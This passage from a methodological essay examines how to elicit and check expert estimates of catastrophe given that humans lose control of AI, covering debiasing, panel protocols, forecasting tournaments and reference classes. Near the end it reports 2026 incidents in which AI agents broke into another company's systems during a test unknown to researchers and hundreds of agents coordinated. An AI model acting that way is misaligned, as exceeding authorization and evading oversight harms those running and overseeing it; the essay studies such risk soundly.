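Organisers should also avoid adding far-fetched outcomes to the list, such as aliens arriving to restore human control. In six experiments on other subjects, adding implausible alternatives often made the main outcome seem more likely, apparently because it looked strong by comparison. The effect appeared when people placed bets or described likelihood without numbers, but not when they gave numerical probabilities. It was larger under time pressure.

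### Ask for the related probabilities and compare them

An expert can also give P(L), P(C|L), P(C|not L) and P(C) separately, so that the organisers can check whether they are consistent. Suppose she says that P(L) is 0.30, P(C|L) is 0.60 and P(C) is 0.10. The first two imply that loss of control and catastrophe both happen with probability 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, which is already more than her 0.10 for catastrophe from any cause.

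Putting her answers into a table of 1,000 possible futures makes the contradiction obvious:

| Futures (illustrative) | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Humans keep control | −80 | 780 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

There can't be −80 futures in which humans keep control and a catastrophe happens. She could fix this by raising P(C) to at least 18%, lowering P(L) to at most 17%, or lowering P(C|L) to at most 33%. The arithmetic doesn't determine which answer to change, so she has to decide which one she believes least.

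Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, found that a table of joint probabilities like this one significantly reduced the number of inconsistent answers. They also argue that when a question involves several events, people only need to estimate probabilities conditional on one event at a time. That would require far fewer questions, but it isn't safe in every case. For example, if two fair coins are flipped, the probability that they match is still 50% after you see one of them, even though seeing both would tell you whether they match.

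The best evidence that this method improves accuracy as well as consistency is in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). People estimated some probabilities directly and others through conditional probabilities, which the researchers then combined. The combined estimates were more reliable than the direct ones when people repeated the questionnaire, and more accurate under a quadratic scoring rule, which penalises each estimate by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The researchers attribute the improvement to smaller random errors and fewer extreme answers.

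How much random error disappears depends on the numbers being combined, and *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a formula for it. The gain would be small in the AI example. If the expert puts P(C|not L) at 0.05 and each of her answers is typically off by 10 points in a random direction, combining P(L), P(C|L) and P(C|not L) gives a P(C) that is typically off by about 9 points.

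That improves P(C), not P(C|L). Calculating P(C|L) by division can make the error much worse. If the expert gives 18% for the joint probability and 30% for P(L), and each is typically off by 5 points, the error in P(C|L) is roughly

0.60 × √((0.05/0.18)² + (0.05/0.30)²) ≈ 0.19

or 19 points. So it is usually better to ask for P(C|L) directly and keep the division as a check.

The expert can also split P(C|L) into cases. She might think humans have a 40% chance of regaining control within a year of losing it. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if they do and 80% if they don't, her P(C|L) should be 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 52%. This kind of combination did well in the 1996 experiment.

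The organisers can also ask experts for P(L|C), the probability that humans had lost control if a catastrophe happened. People tend to remember other possible causes when they reason backwards from an effect. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports this in both undergraduates and medical professionals. An expert who has just estimated P(L|C) may therefore realise that her estimate of P(C) left out nuclear war.

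None of these comparisons can show that an expert is wrong if her answers are consistent. Someone who has overlooked every way to recover from loss of control could answer 30%, 95%, 5% and 32%, and the numbers would fit together. An expert can also calculate her last answer from the others, so it helps to ask for P(C) on a different day.

### Have people argue for another outcome

Explaining how something could happen makes it seem more likely, as the election experiment showed. The usual remedy is to have people explain how a different outcome could happen before they give a probability.

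In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) tested this on 115 baseball fans early in the 1993 season. The fans read about the seven teams in a division and then estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win it. Before estimating, some had to explain why the Expos might win, and some also had to explain a win by another team.

| Wins the fans explained first | Average chance given to the Expos |
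|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% |

Explaining an Expos win added 23 points, and also explaining a win by another reasonable team removed most or all of the increase. Explaining a win by the Marlins, a brand new team that almost everybody expected to finish last, made no significant difference. People who struggle to make a case for an alternative may conclude that the case is weak.

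Considering an alternative other than the exact opposite can also reduce the bias. In another of their experiments, 307 students read about two firefighters and judged whether taking risks goes with success in the job. The evidence was balanced, and students who explained nothing estimated a correlation of 0.32 on average. The average was 0.65 among those who explained why risk-takers would do better and −0.17 among those who explained why they would do worse. But students who explained any two of the three possible relationships (positive, negative or none) gave averages between 0.26 and 0.33.

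When 548 students judged an upcoming football game, those who explained both a close win and a convincing win showed no bias in their predictions, even though both were wins for the same team. Their memory was still biased, since they recalled facts more favourable to that team than students who explained nothing did. Hirt and Markman think a second explanation makes people realise that the outcome is less predictable than it seemed, so they start to consider other possibilities on their own.

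This is good evidence that the method cancels the effect of having just explained something, but it doesn't show that the resulting estimates are accurate. The fans who explained nothing gave the Expos 46%, but on average they ranked the Phillies slightly higher. Giving the Phillies 46% too would have left only 8% for the other five teams. Naming the Expos in the question may have inflated the estimate before anyone explained anything.

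General appeals to be fair seem to work less well. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that asking people to consider the opposite corrected their judgments more than telling them to be as unbiased as possible, in experiments on social issues and on judgments of personality.

Training may also help people do this without a reminder. Sellier et al. (2019) found that people made better decisions in a realistic business case after playing a game that warned them about biases and gave them practice and feedback. The trained players' written answers suggest that they spent less effort looking for support for their first idea. However, deciding a business case is very different from estimating what would follow a loss of control.

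#### When asking for alternatives backfires

Asking people for ten alternatives can be a mistake, even if asking for one helps. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker showed why in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002). Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned who had won, then listed ways the war could have gone differently. All the students estimated how likely one side's victory had been, and the table converts their answers into the probability of the outcome they had read about. The control group didn't know the result, so its figures are for either side winning.

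| Average probability of the reported outcome | 56 students | 79 students |
|---|---|---|
| Not told who won | 45% | 48% |
| Told who won, listed nothing | – | 58% |
| Told who won, asked for two alternatives | 55% | 54% |
| Told who won, asked for ten alternatives | 76% | 68% |

Students asked for ten alternatives became more convinced that the war could only have ended one way. They found the task hard, and those in the smaller experiment listed fewer than seven on average. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few alternatives existed, much like the people who struggled to recall 12 times they had been assertive.

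Asking for two alternatives did no harm, but it didn't clearly help either, because the difference between 54% and 58% was too small to rule out chance. The experiments didn't test any number between two and ten, so they don't show how many alternatives it takes to do harm.

The students were also judging a war whose outcome they already knew, while P(C|L) is about the future. But the same thing could easily happen to an AI researcher asked to list ten ways humanity could recover from losing control. She might run out after four, take that as a sign that recovery is unlikely, and raise her estimate of catastrophe. Asking her for ten routes to extinction might lower her estimate in the same way. It is safer to ask her for one or two alternatives she finds believable, and the organisers can supply the rest as a list.

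### Separate the writers from the estimators

People who have spent months writing a takeover scenario may find it hard to judge how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* proposes that an agency write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and that a separate group of underwriters (people who price insurance) estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The agency would then combine their estimates with what has happened in the meantime, publish the result and write another scenario.

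Carpenter and colleagues worry mainly about catastrophes that nobody has imagined, so they want many scenarios. But they recognise that writers may exaggerate, and separating the writers from the underwriters is supposed to let the underwriters read each scenario sceptically. To illustrate, suppose a writer describes a disaster that would cost $10 trillion and believes it has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $100 billion a year. If the underwriters examine the steps in the scenario and decide the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss falls to $1 billion a year.

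Separating the underwriters from the writers achieves little if both groups are equally anxious. The paper also works through this case and finds that the exaggerated estimate could make a regulator delay or ban a technology without good reason.

Nobody seems to have tested the proposal, and the paper offers a mathematical model but no trial. The model assumes that writers and underwriters work independently and that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. It measures the bias of an analyst who ignores the scenarios by comparing that analyst's estimate with the one the process produces. The model therefore can't show that separate estimators are less biased. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the idea is useful is to try it. The government's insurance exercise shows that companies can do something similar, but it asks mainly for losses, and their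 answers haven't been checked against a real attack.

The experiment on the invasion of Poland gives reason to doubt that separating scenario writers from estimators is enough. Those forecasters hadn't written the scenario, but one line about an invasion still seems to have raised their estimate. Separation may remove a writer's attachment to a story but not its effect on readers. A trial could randomly assign experts to write a takeover scenario, read one, or see only the definitions of L and C. If the readers' estimates were as high as the writers', it would be better not to show estimators the stories at all.

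The choice of scenarios also matters. Carpenter and colleagues warn that writers may prefer dramatic events, or ones that resemble disasters they already know. The paper recommends that any exercise that includes the worst possible outcome also consider humanity's best response. For P(C|L), some of the writers should describe how people regain control. The paper also suggests keeping some scenarios private, because a misaligned AI system might read the published ones and do something else.

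### Adjust inconsistent answers statistically

When an expert's answers contradict each other, the organisers can replace them with the nearest set of numbers that satisfies the rules of probability. This requires no training and no extra time from the expert.

The best evidence for it comes from a 2018 study by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami. They gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with four competing hypotheses and asked for the probability of each. Some of the analysts had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that intelligence agencies recommend. In this method, the analyst marks on a grid which evidence fits which hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

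The analysts who used the grid were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent than those of analysts who used no particular method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, and then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

Some of that improvement comes from the averaging. The researchers could also calculate the correct answer to their problem, which no one can do for P(C|L). Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel found in a related paper that trained analysts skipped some of the steps, so the method might do better if people followed it fully. Still, agencies had been teaching it for years, and simple arithmetic on the finished answers helped far more.

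There is more than one way to make estimates add up to 100%, though, and the results can differ. The physicians' estimates for the farmer with a heart attack added up to 164%. Dividing each one by 1.64 turns the 14% chance that he dies in hospital into 9%. Another common method makes the sum of the squared changes as small as possible without letting any probability go below zero. It turns the 14% into 0%, which is absurd for a man who has just had a heart attack.

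Squared changes also give an odd result for the expert whose answers implied −80 futures. With her 5% for P(C|not L) included, the adjustment works out as follows:

| Probability (illustrative) | Her answer | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| P(L) | 30% | 27% |
| P(C\|L) | 60% | 58% |
| P(C\|not L) | 5% | 0.6% |
| P(C) | 10% | 16% |

The formula barely changes her P(C|L). Cutting it by one point lowers the implied P(C) by only 0.3 points, so changing the other numbers takes less adjustment. The formula also cuts her estimate of the danger from nuclear war and other causes to almost zero, although she had probably thought carefully about that estimate. If her P(C|L) was badly wrong, this adjustment wouldn't fix it.

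### A worked questionnaire

Everything in this example is illustrative. The expert is an imaginary AI researcher who hasn't written any takeover scenarios for the organisers. They give her two definitions and no stories:

- *L:* before 2051, at least ten governments declare that they have tried for 30 days to shut down AI systems and failed.
- *C:* by the end of 2060, at least a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period, from any cause.

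She answers the first question a day before the others.

1. How likely is C? *9%.*
2. How likely is L? *20%.*
3. Suppose L happens. How likely is C? *70%.*
4. Suppose L doesn't happen. How likely is C? *4%.*
5. Suppose C happens. How likely is it that L happens too? *75%.*
6. Describe one believable way the world could avoid C after L, and then a second. *She writes that governments cut the power to enough data centres to stop the systems, and then that the systems keep running but have little reason to harm anyone.*
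7. Suppose L happens. Divide 100% among the outcomes on list A.
8. A week later, do the same for list B.
9. Look at all your answers and change any that you no longer believe.

Both lists describe the world at the end of 2060:

| List A | Answer | List B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C has happened | 44% | C, and nobody is left | 10% |
| No C, and humans have regained control | 24% | C, and AI systems rule the survivors | 18% |
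| No C, and stray AI systems have little power | 13% | C, and AI systems don't rule the survivors | 24% |
| No C, and AI systems rule some countries | 10% | No C, and humans have regained control | 24% |
| No C, and AI systems rule everywhere | 9% | No C, and humans haven't regained control | 24% |

Before question 9, the organisers show her three problems with her answers.

Her answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 imply that P(C) is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 17%, nearly twice the 9% she gave on the first day.

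Her P(C|L) was 70% when they asked for it directly, but the catastrophes add up to 44% on list A and 52% on list B. The lists differ by 8 points, and the equal shares for catastrophe (20% and 60%) differ by 40, so she seems to be moving a fifth of the way towards equal shares. Her considered view, v, should then satisfy

0.8 × v + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.44

which gives 50%.

Her answer to question 5 also points to a lower number. If 75% of catastrophes come with loss of control, a catastrophe with loss of control is three times as likely as one without it. She puts the probability of a catastrophe without loss of control at 0.80 × 0.04 = 3.2%, so the probability of one with it should be 3 × 3.2% = 9.6%. Dividing that by her 20% for L gives a P(C|L) of 48%.

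She decides she had been picturing a single disaster when she answered 70%, and lowers her answer to 50%. She keeps her answers to questions 2 and 4 and recalculates the others.

| Probability (illustrative) | First answer | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| P(L) | 20% | 20% |
| P(C\|L) | 70% | 50% |
| P(C\|not L) | 4% | 4% |
| P(C) | 9% | 13% |
| P(L\|C) | 75% | 76% |

If the organisers had skipped the later questions and adjusted only her first four answers using the squared-changes method, her P(C|L) would have been 69%.

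She could also have kept her 70% after looking at the same three problems, perhaps because she knows something about AI systems that the lists led her to discount. Her answers would still be consistent if she raised P(C) to 17% and P(L|C) to 81%.

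## How can expert panels be run and checked when the event has never happened?

A panel can draw on more knowledge than the imaginary researcher who worked alone on that questionnaire. But its members may copy each other or defer to whoever is most famous, and somebody has to combine their answers. Researchers have developed protocols for these problems, but have tested them mostly on questions whose answers they could look up or wait for.

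Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the usual way to hold forecasters to account: tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Nobody can check estimates of P(C|L) this way. Harford notes that the method is unsatisfactory when the forecast is that everyone will die, and if humans never lose control, there is no outcome to score.

### Four ways to run a panel

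In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire without meeting. A coordinator shows everyone the group's answers and reasons with the names removed, and the experts answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for them to change their minds without losing face.

In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts research a question and answer it privately, discuss the answers with a facilitator's help, and then privately answer again. The organisers average the second set of answers, so the experts don't have to agree. For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest.

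SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is designed to reach agreement instead. The experts write down their own judgements, discuss them with a facilitator, and settle on a single probability distribution. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the whole discussion, so they can agree on a distribution without all believing it themselves.

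The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The organisers mix in "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers they know and the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she judges her uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers should fall below her lowest values, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above her highest values.

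| 20 seed questions (illustrative) | Below 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Expert B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.001 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The true values fell outside Expert B's ranges nine times out of 20, when this should have happened about twice. The organisers weight each expert by multiplying this score by a second one, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if B's ranges were narrow enough to make her second score twice A's, A would get over 99% of the weight. Many studies also set a minimum calibration score, and B would then get no weight.

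### How well the protocols do on questions with answers

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999. Delphi panels beat the plain average of people's first answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. That is a decent record, although in many of the experiments students answered general knowledge questions. In trials of IDEA on geopolitical and environmental questions, answers usually improved somewhat after the discussion. Researchers have tested SHELF much less.

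Cooke's model has the most data behind it, because every study that uses it includes seed questions, whose answers are known. But using the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them makes the method look better than it is. Robert Clemen set the weights on some seed questions and tested them on others. In 2008 he reported that weighting by performance beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, though if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about a fifth of the time. Abigail Colson and Cooke later ran a similar check on 33 newer studies, and performance weights did better in most of them.

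Structured panels probably do modestly better than unstructured ones, and weighting experts by their test results probably helps when the test questions resemble the real one. It's hard to say which test questions would resemble a question about losing control of AI.

### A panel on AI-enabled cyber attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ran a modified Delphi panel under the IDEA protocol on a risk with existing data. They modelled nine kinds of cyber attack and asked human experts about one, ransomware attacks on small businesses by attackers in the middle of a five-step scale from hobbyists to the most capable states.

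The model calculates yearly damage from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The researchers first used past cases and published data to set a baseline for each factor, assuming AI gave attackers no real help. Experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve a particular test problem. The problems came from two benchmarks and ranged from easy to very hard.

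The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten factors and five difficulty levels, so a full set of answers required 50 best guesses, each with a range, a confidence level and a written reason. A second round followed an online workshop facilitated by superforecasters. The whole process takes weeks or months. To save time, the researchers didn't ask about any factor whose baseline probability was at least 85%.

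Two experts gave odd answers. One seems to have ignored the stated baseline and gave an estimate only a third as high for a world in which attackers had AI to help them. Another gave the same estimate for every problem linked to one factor, which implies that AI able to solve only the easiest problem would help attackers as much as AI able to solve the hardest. Neither answer is strictly impossible. The first expert, for example, may have thought the baseline was wrong. But the answers are still surprising from specialists working in their own field with the relevant figure in front of them.

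The experts also varied widely in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's should normally give a wider range. Murray and colleagues tested this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of their best guesses from the group's. A score of 1 means that the range always widened with distance. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. A low score doesn't prove overconfidence, because the outlier might be right.

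Experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. That may only be because a probability can't go above 100%, while estimates of these quantities have no such limit.

When the researchers combined the experts' answers, they took all the factors in each simulation from a single expert. This matters for anyone who wants to copy the paper's method, because mixing different people's answers lowered the forum survey's average from 17% to 9.6%.

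The other choice is more doubtful. The researchers asked experts for the chance that each step of an attack succeeds given only that the previous step succeeded. They say this is equivalent to assuming that all the earlier steps succeeded, but in general it isn't. In the earlier four-step example, the right answer is 33%, but assuming only the previous step gives 28%. They argue that knowing how capable the AI is captures some of the dependence between steps, which seems right. Many experts probably also assumed that all the earlier steps had succeeded.

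#### Panels of language models

Fifty answers per expert for nine attack models is too much work for most people, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The total increase in risk implied by the humans' answers could be more than ten times as large as that implied by the language model's. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, and sometimes gave a lower risk for more capable AI.

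The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a newer project described by Harford, uses AI systems to estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters, from a billion pounds in losses or a thousand deaths up to the death of a tenth of humanity. Their estimates for the largest disaster are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. If these estimates are as cautious as those of the simulated cyber experts, they may be too low. But the comparison may not hold, because forecasting pandemics and wars is a different task from guessing the number of ransomware gangs.

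### What would change for a question about loss of control

If the cyber panel's method were used to estimate P(C|L), the probability of catastrophe given loss of control, the biggest loss would be the baseline. Criminals have attacked small businesses thousands of times, so the cyber panel had a starting figure, and the organisers noticed when someone's answer didn't fit it. No such figure exists for P(C|L), and if the organisers made one up, they would be anchoring the panel on their own opinion.

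A range for P(C|L) would also mean something different from a range for a quantity that can be counted. If an expert says there are probably between 50 and 400 ransomware groups, someone could check that by counting them, but if she says P(C|L) is between 20% and 70%, there is nothing to count. The organisers could instead ask her where her estimate might end up after a month of full-time research, which at least has a clear meaning.

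The choice of panelists would matter far more. The nine cyber experts were the ones who agreed to take part, and people who disagree moderately about ransomware can still produce a usable average. People disagree much more about AI risk. Suppose a panel of nine is drawn from the Forecasting Research Institute's 22 people with opposing views, and each member gives their group's figure, 20% for the worried and 0.12% for the sceptics. With five worried members, the median is 20%. If a sceptic replaces one of them, the median falls to 0.12%. The average falls only from 11% to 9%, so it depends less on who takes part, but nobody on the panel holds a view close to it.

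The organisers of such a panel should therefore invite people from each group in proportions they can defend, and publish each group's answers separately. SHELF's impartial observer would be hard to use here because both sides would have to agree on what a neutral person would conclude from their argument, which is much of what they disagree about.

### Accuracy on questions that have already resolved

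If a panel can't be scored on catastrophe, the organisers can score it on something they can observe sooner. The largest attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and experts deliberated in four stages over four months. The organisers designed the tournament to reward accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

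By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. On four questions about AI progress, the forecasters had badly underestimated what happened:

| AI result that occurred | Probability from subject experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
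| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four results give only limited reason to trust the experts, who were also more worried about extinction. AI that is unexpectedly good at one of these tests will tend to be good at the others, so the results are closer to one surprise than four. The forecasters erred the other way on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

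Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts did much better than a typical individual, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The trend rule can't be used for P(C|L) because there is no trend. Accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks, so selecting the best short-term forecasters wouldn't have favored either side. It is also unknown how far short-term forecasting skill carries over to long-range questions. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on long-range forecasting.

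Underestimating AI progress also mostly means misjudging when dangerous AI might arrive. Someone who was wrong about AI's progress on the Mathematical Olympiad could still be right that governments would manage to shut down rogue systems. A better test for P(C|L) would use questions about how institutions respond to failures, such as how quickly companies fix a dangerous fault after it becomes public. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel a question of roughly this sort, about how likely a major government was to restrict the release of an AI model.

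#### Why a good record says little about tiny risks

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't be used to tell whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows and reports the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The first is better, but they say it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing this in the scores under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

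Those enormous numbers assume that the two people forecast different events. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions and so has much the same luck, which reduces the number needed to roughly 100,000 under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. The two forecasters give identical answers to the rest, so those questions wouldn't help tell them apart. A tournament made up entirely of rare events would therefore need about 1,000 questions. That is hard but not hopeless, although the events would still have to resemble AI catastrophe for the result to be useful.

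The problem is also milder for P(C|L), because few people put it near 1%, and showing that someone's 50% forecasts should have been 20% takes far fewer questions than checking forecasts near 1%.

### Predicting what another panel will say

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters straight away by scoring them on how well they predict each other's forecasts. For example, organisers could split a group into two panels and pay each member according to how close they come to the other panel's median. The tournament used this kind of incentive for its long-run questions. Narayanan and Kapoor report that researchers also tried it on questions like the effect of Covid-19 policies, and that it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

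The idea is that the truth is the easiest thing for two separate panels to agree on. If a forecaster expects the others to study the evidence carefully, the best way to predict their answers is to do the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that reciprocal scoring works for AI catastrophe. The argument for it depends on two assumptions, that more effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no better way to guess what others will say than to seek it. The two think the evidence on AI risk is too thin for the first assumption. The second has been less plausible since the tournament published its medians, because someone who wants to match another panel can now start from those figures. The medians for human extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

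The two panels can also make the same mistake. If both forget that humans might regain control, both may say 80%, and everyone gets a reward. An expert who believes P(C|L) is 30% but thinks the other panel will say 60% can also expect to earn more by saying 60%. The organisers could make experts less likely to hide their own view by asking for both their own estimate and their prediction of the other panel's answer, although they could only reward the prediction.

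The method might be more useful for measuring whether people understand each other. If worried experts and sceptics can each predict the other group's median, their disagreement probably isn't due to either side misreading the question or the other side's argument.

### Looking for early indicators

Experts can also say in advance what would change their minds. In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a case study that applied one method for this, called conditional trees, to AI risk. Experts start from the event they care about and look for an earlier, observable event that would change their estimate a lot. They can then do the same for that earlier event, which produces a branching set of questions with dates. For each earlier event, forecasters estimate the probability of the final event both if the earlier one happens and if it doesn't.

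Suppose an expert's P(C|L) is 50%, and she thinks it would be encouraging to see a government shut down a misbehaving AI system quickly:

| By the end of 2031 (illustrative) | Probability | Her P(C\|L) would then be |
|---|---|---|
| A government shuts down a misbehaving AI system within a week, against its developer's wishes | 20% | 35% |
| This doesn't happen | 80% | 54% |

The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 50%. This rules out a common kind of cheating, in which an expert says that one result would raise her estimate but the opposite result wouldn't lower it. It also shows how informative the indicator is. She sees a 20% chance that it will move her estimate by 15 points and an 80% chance that it will move it by about 4, which averages 6 points.

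Real indicators may not be very informative. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the 22 people with opposing views looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their beliefs most. They expected one of the best questions to close the gap between the groups by only about 5%, or one percentage point out of 20. The participants apparently expect to still disagree in 2030 whatever happens before then. They also chose indicators for the overall risk, while the useful ones for P(C|L) would be about recovery.

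With an indicator, the expert commits to a change in her estimate before she knows the result, so other people can check whether she makes it. The indicator doesn't show whether her 35% is right.

### Reference classes

Forecasters often start with how frequently similar events have happened and then adjust for the differences. Freitas-Groff tried this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), using six reference classes for superhuman AI, including newly intelligent species, past inventions and product defects. He gave reasons for and against relying on each one.

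| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that go extinct | 0% to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Other alleged extinction risks, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0% to 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources that organisations control | 5% to 50% | 20% |

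The estimated chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were combined. The estimated share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%. He calls the exercise rough and says to treat the results as a starting point.

No past invention has wiped out humanity, so the 3.9% needs some explanation. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard assumption about how likely the unknown rate is to take different values, called a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

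0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimate is 6.3% with seven such inventions and 0.6% with 81. It therefore depends almost entirely on how many inventions one counts as threatening, which is a matter of opinion.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" because each side can keep proposing reference classes that support its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that people can at least see which class they would need to get a high or low estimate. By his figures, the case for high risk depends heavily on what humans did to other animals.

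The animal comparison is also the closest of his classes to P(C|L). When humans arrived, other species lost whatever control they had over their surroundings, so the share that died out is a sort of P(extinction|loss of control). His other classes start from the arrival of an invention or a threat, and are closer to the estimates that assume AGI. Dividing the extinction estimate by the estimate for control would not give P(C|L), because the estimate for control is mostly an expected share of resources, not the probability that AI takes over.

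Narayanan and Kapoor reject this approach for AI. They accept that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from data on similar drivers, and that astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size to frequency. But they think animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems too strong for P(C|L), which takes the loss of control as given. Past disasters provide some evidence about how people cope once things have gone wrong, even if only enough to make both 1% and 99% look overconfident.

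Harford suggests that small AI losses, which people can observe, might help to predict large ones. The same contrast with asteroids applies here, because small losses could help only if someone can work out how much rarer AI disasters become as they get bigger.

### The incidents of 2026

One possible reference class is AI agents that have already acted without authorization. According to insider.gr, OpenAI disclosed in late July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and that the researchers running the test did not know at the time. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI and the independent research group METR later reported that hundreds of agents had coordinated.

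Under a loose definition, these were losses of control, and none of them ended in catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst counts five independent cases. If P(C|L) were p, the chance of five cases in a row without a catastrophe would be (1 − p)⁵. To find the highest value of p that five good outcomes don't make very surprising, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

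The result is a 95% upper bound of about 45%. Five cases without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with P(C|L) being anywhere from zero to nearly a half. Getting the bound down takes many more:

| Independent cases, no catastrophe | 95% upper bound on P(C\|L) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |

The upper bound isn't a best guess. Freitas-Groff's formula for inventions gives about 8% for the same five cases, but that number also depends on the prior.

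Even the 45% bound assumes that the five incidents are independent, which they aren't really if similar models were going through similar tests at about the same time. If the five amount to only two separate pieces of evidence, the bound rises to 78%. Any list of past cases will also consist only of ones people survived, however dangerous such events are, because nobody would be around to record a loss of control that ended in human extinction.

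These incidents also only weakly resemble a takeover. OpenAI was still running its own business and released its next model in early September. Nothing in the reports suggests that humanity had lost the ability to stop the agents. Under a definition that requires control to be extremely costly to regain, there are no cases, and the upper bound is 100%.

An analyst with the loose definition could therefore accept the incidents as evidence and still be almost as worried about a takeover. Suppose 95% of losses of control are small, like these, and never end in catastrophe, while the other 5% are large and end in catastrophe 60% of the time. P(C|L) is then only 3%. The analyst would expect five harmless cases, and seeing them wouldn't change the 60% estimate for large losses.

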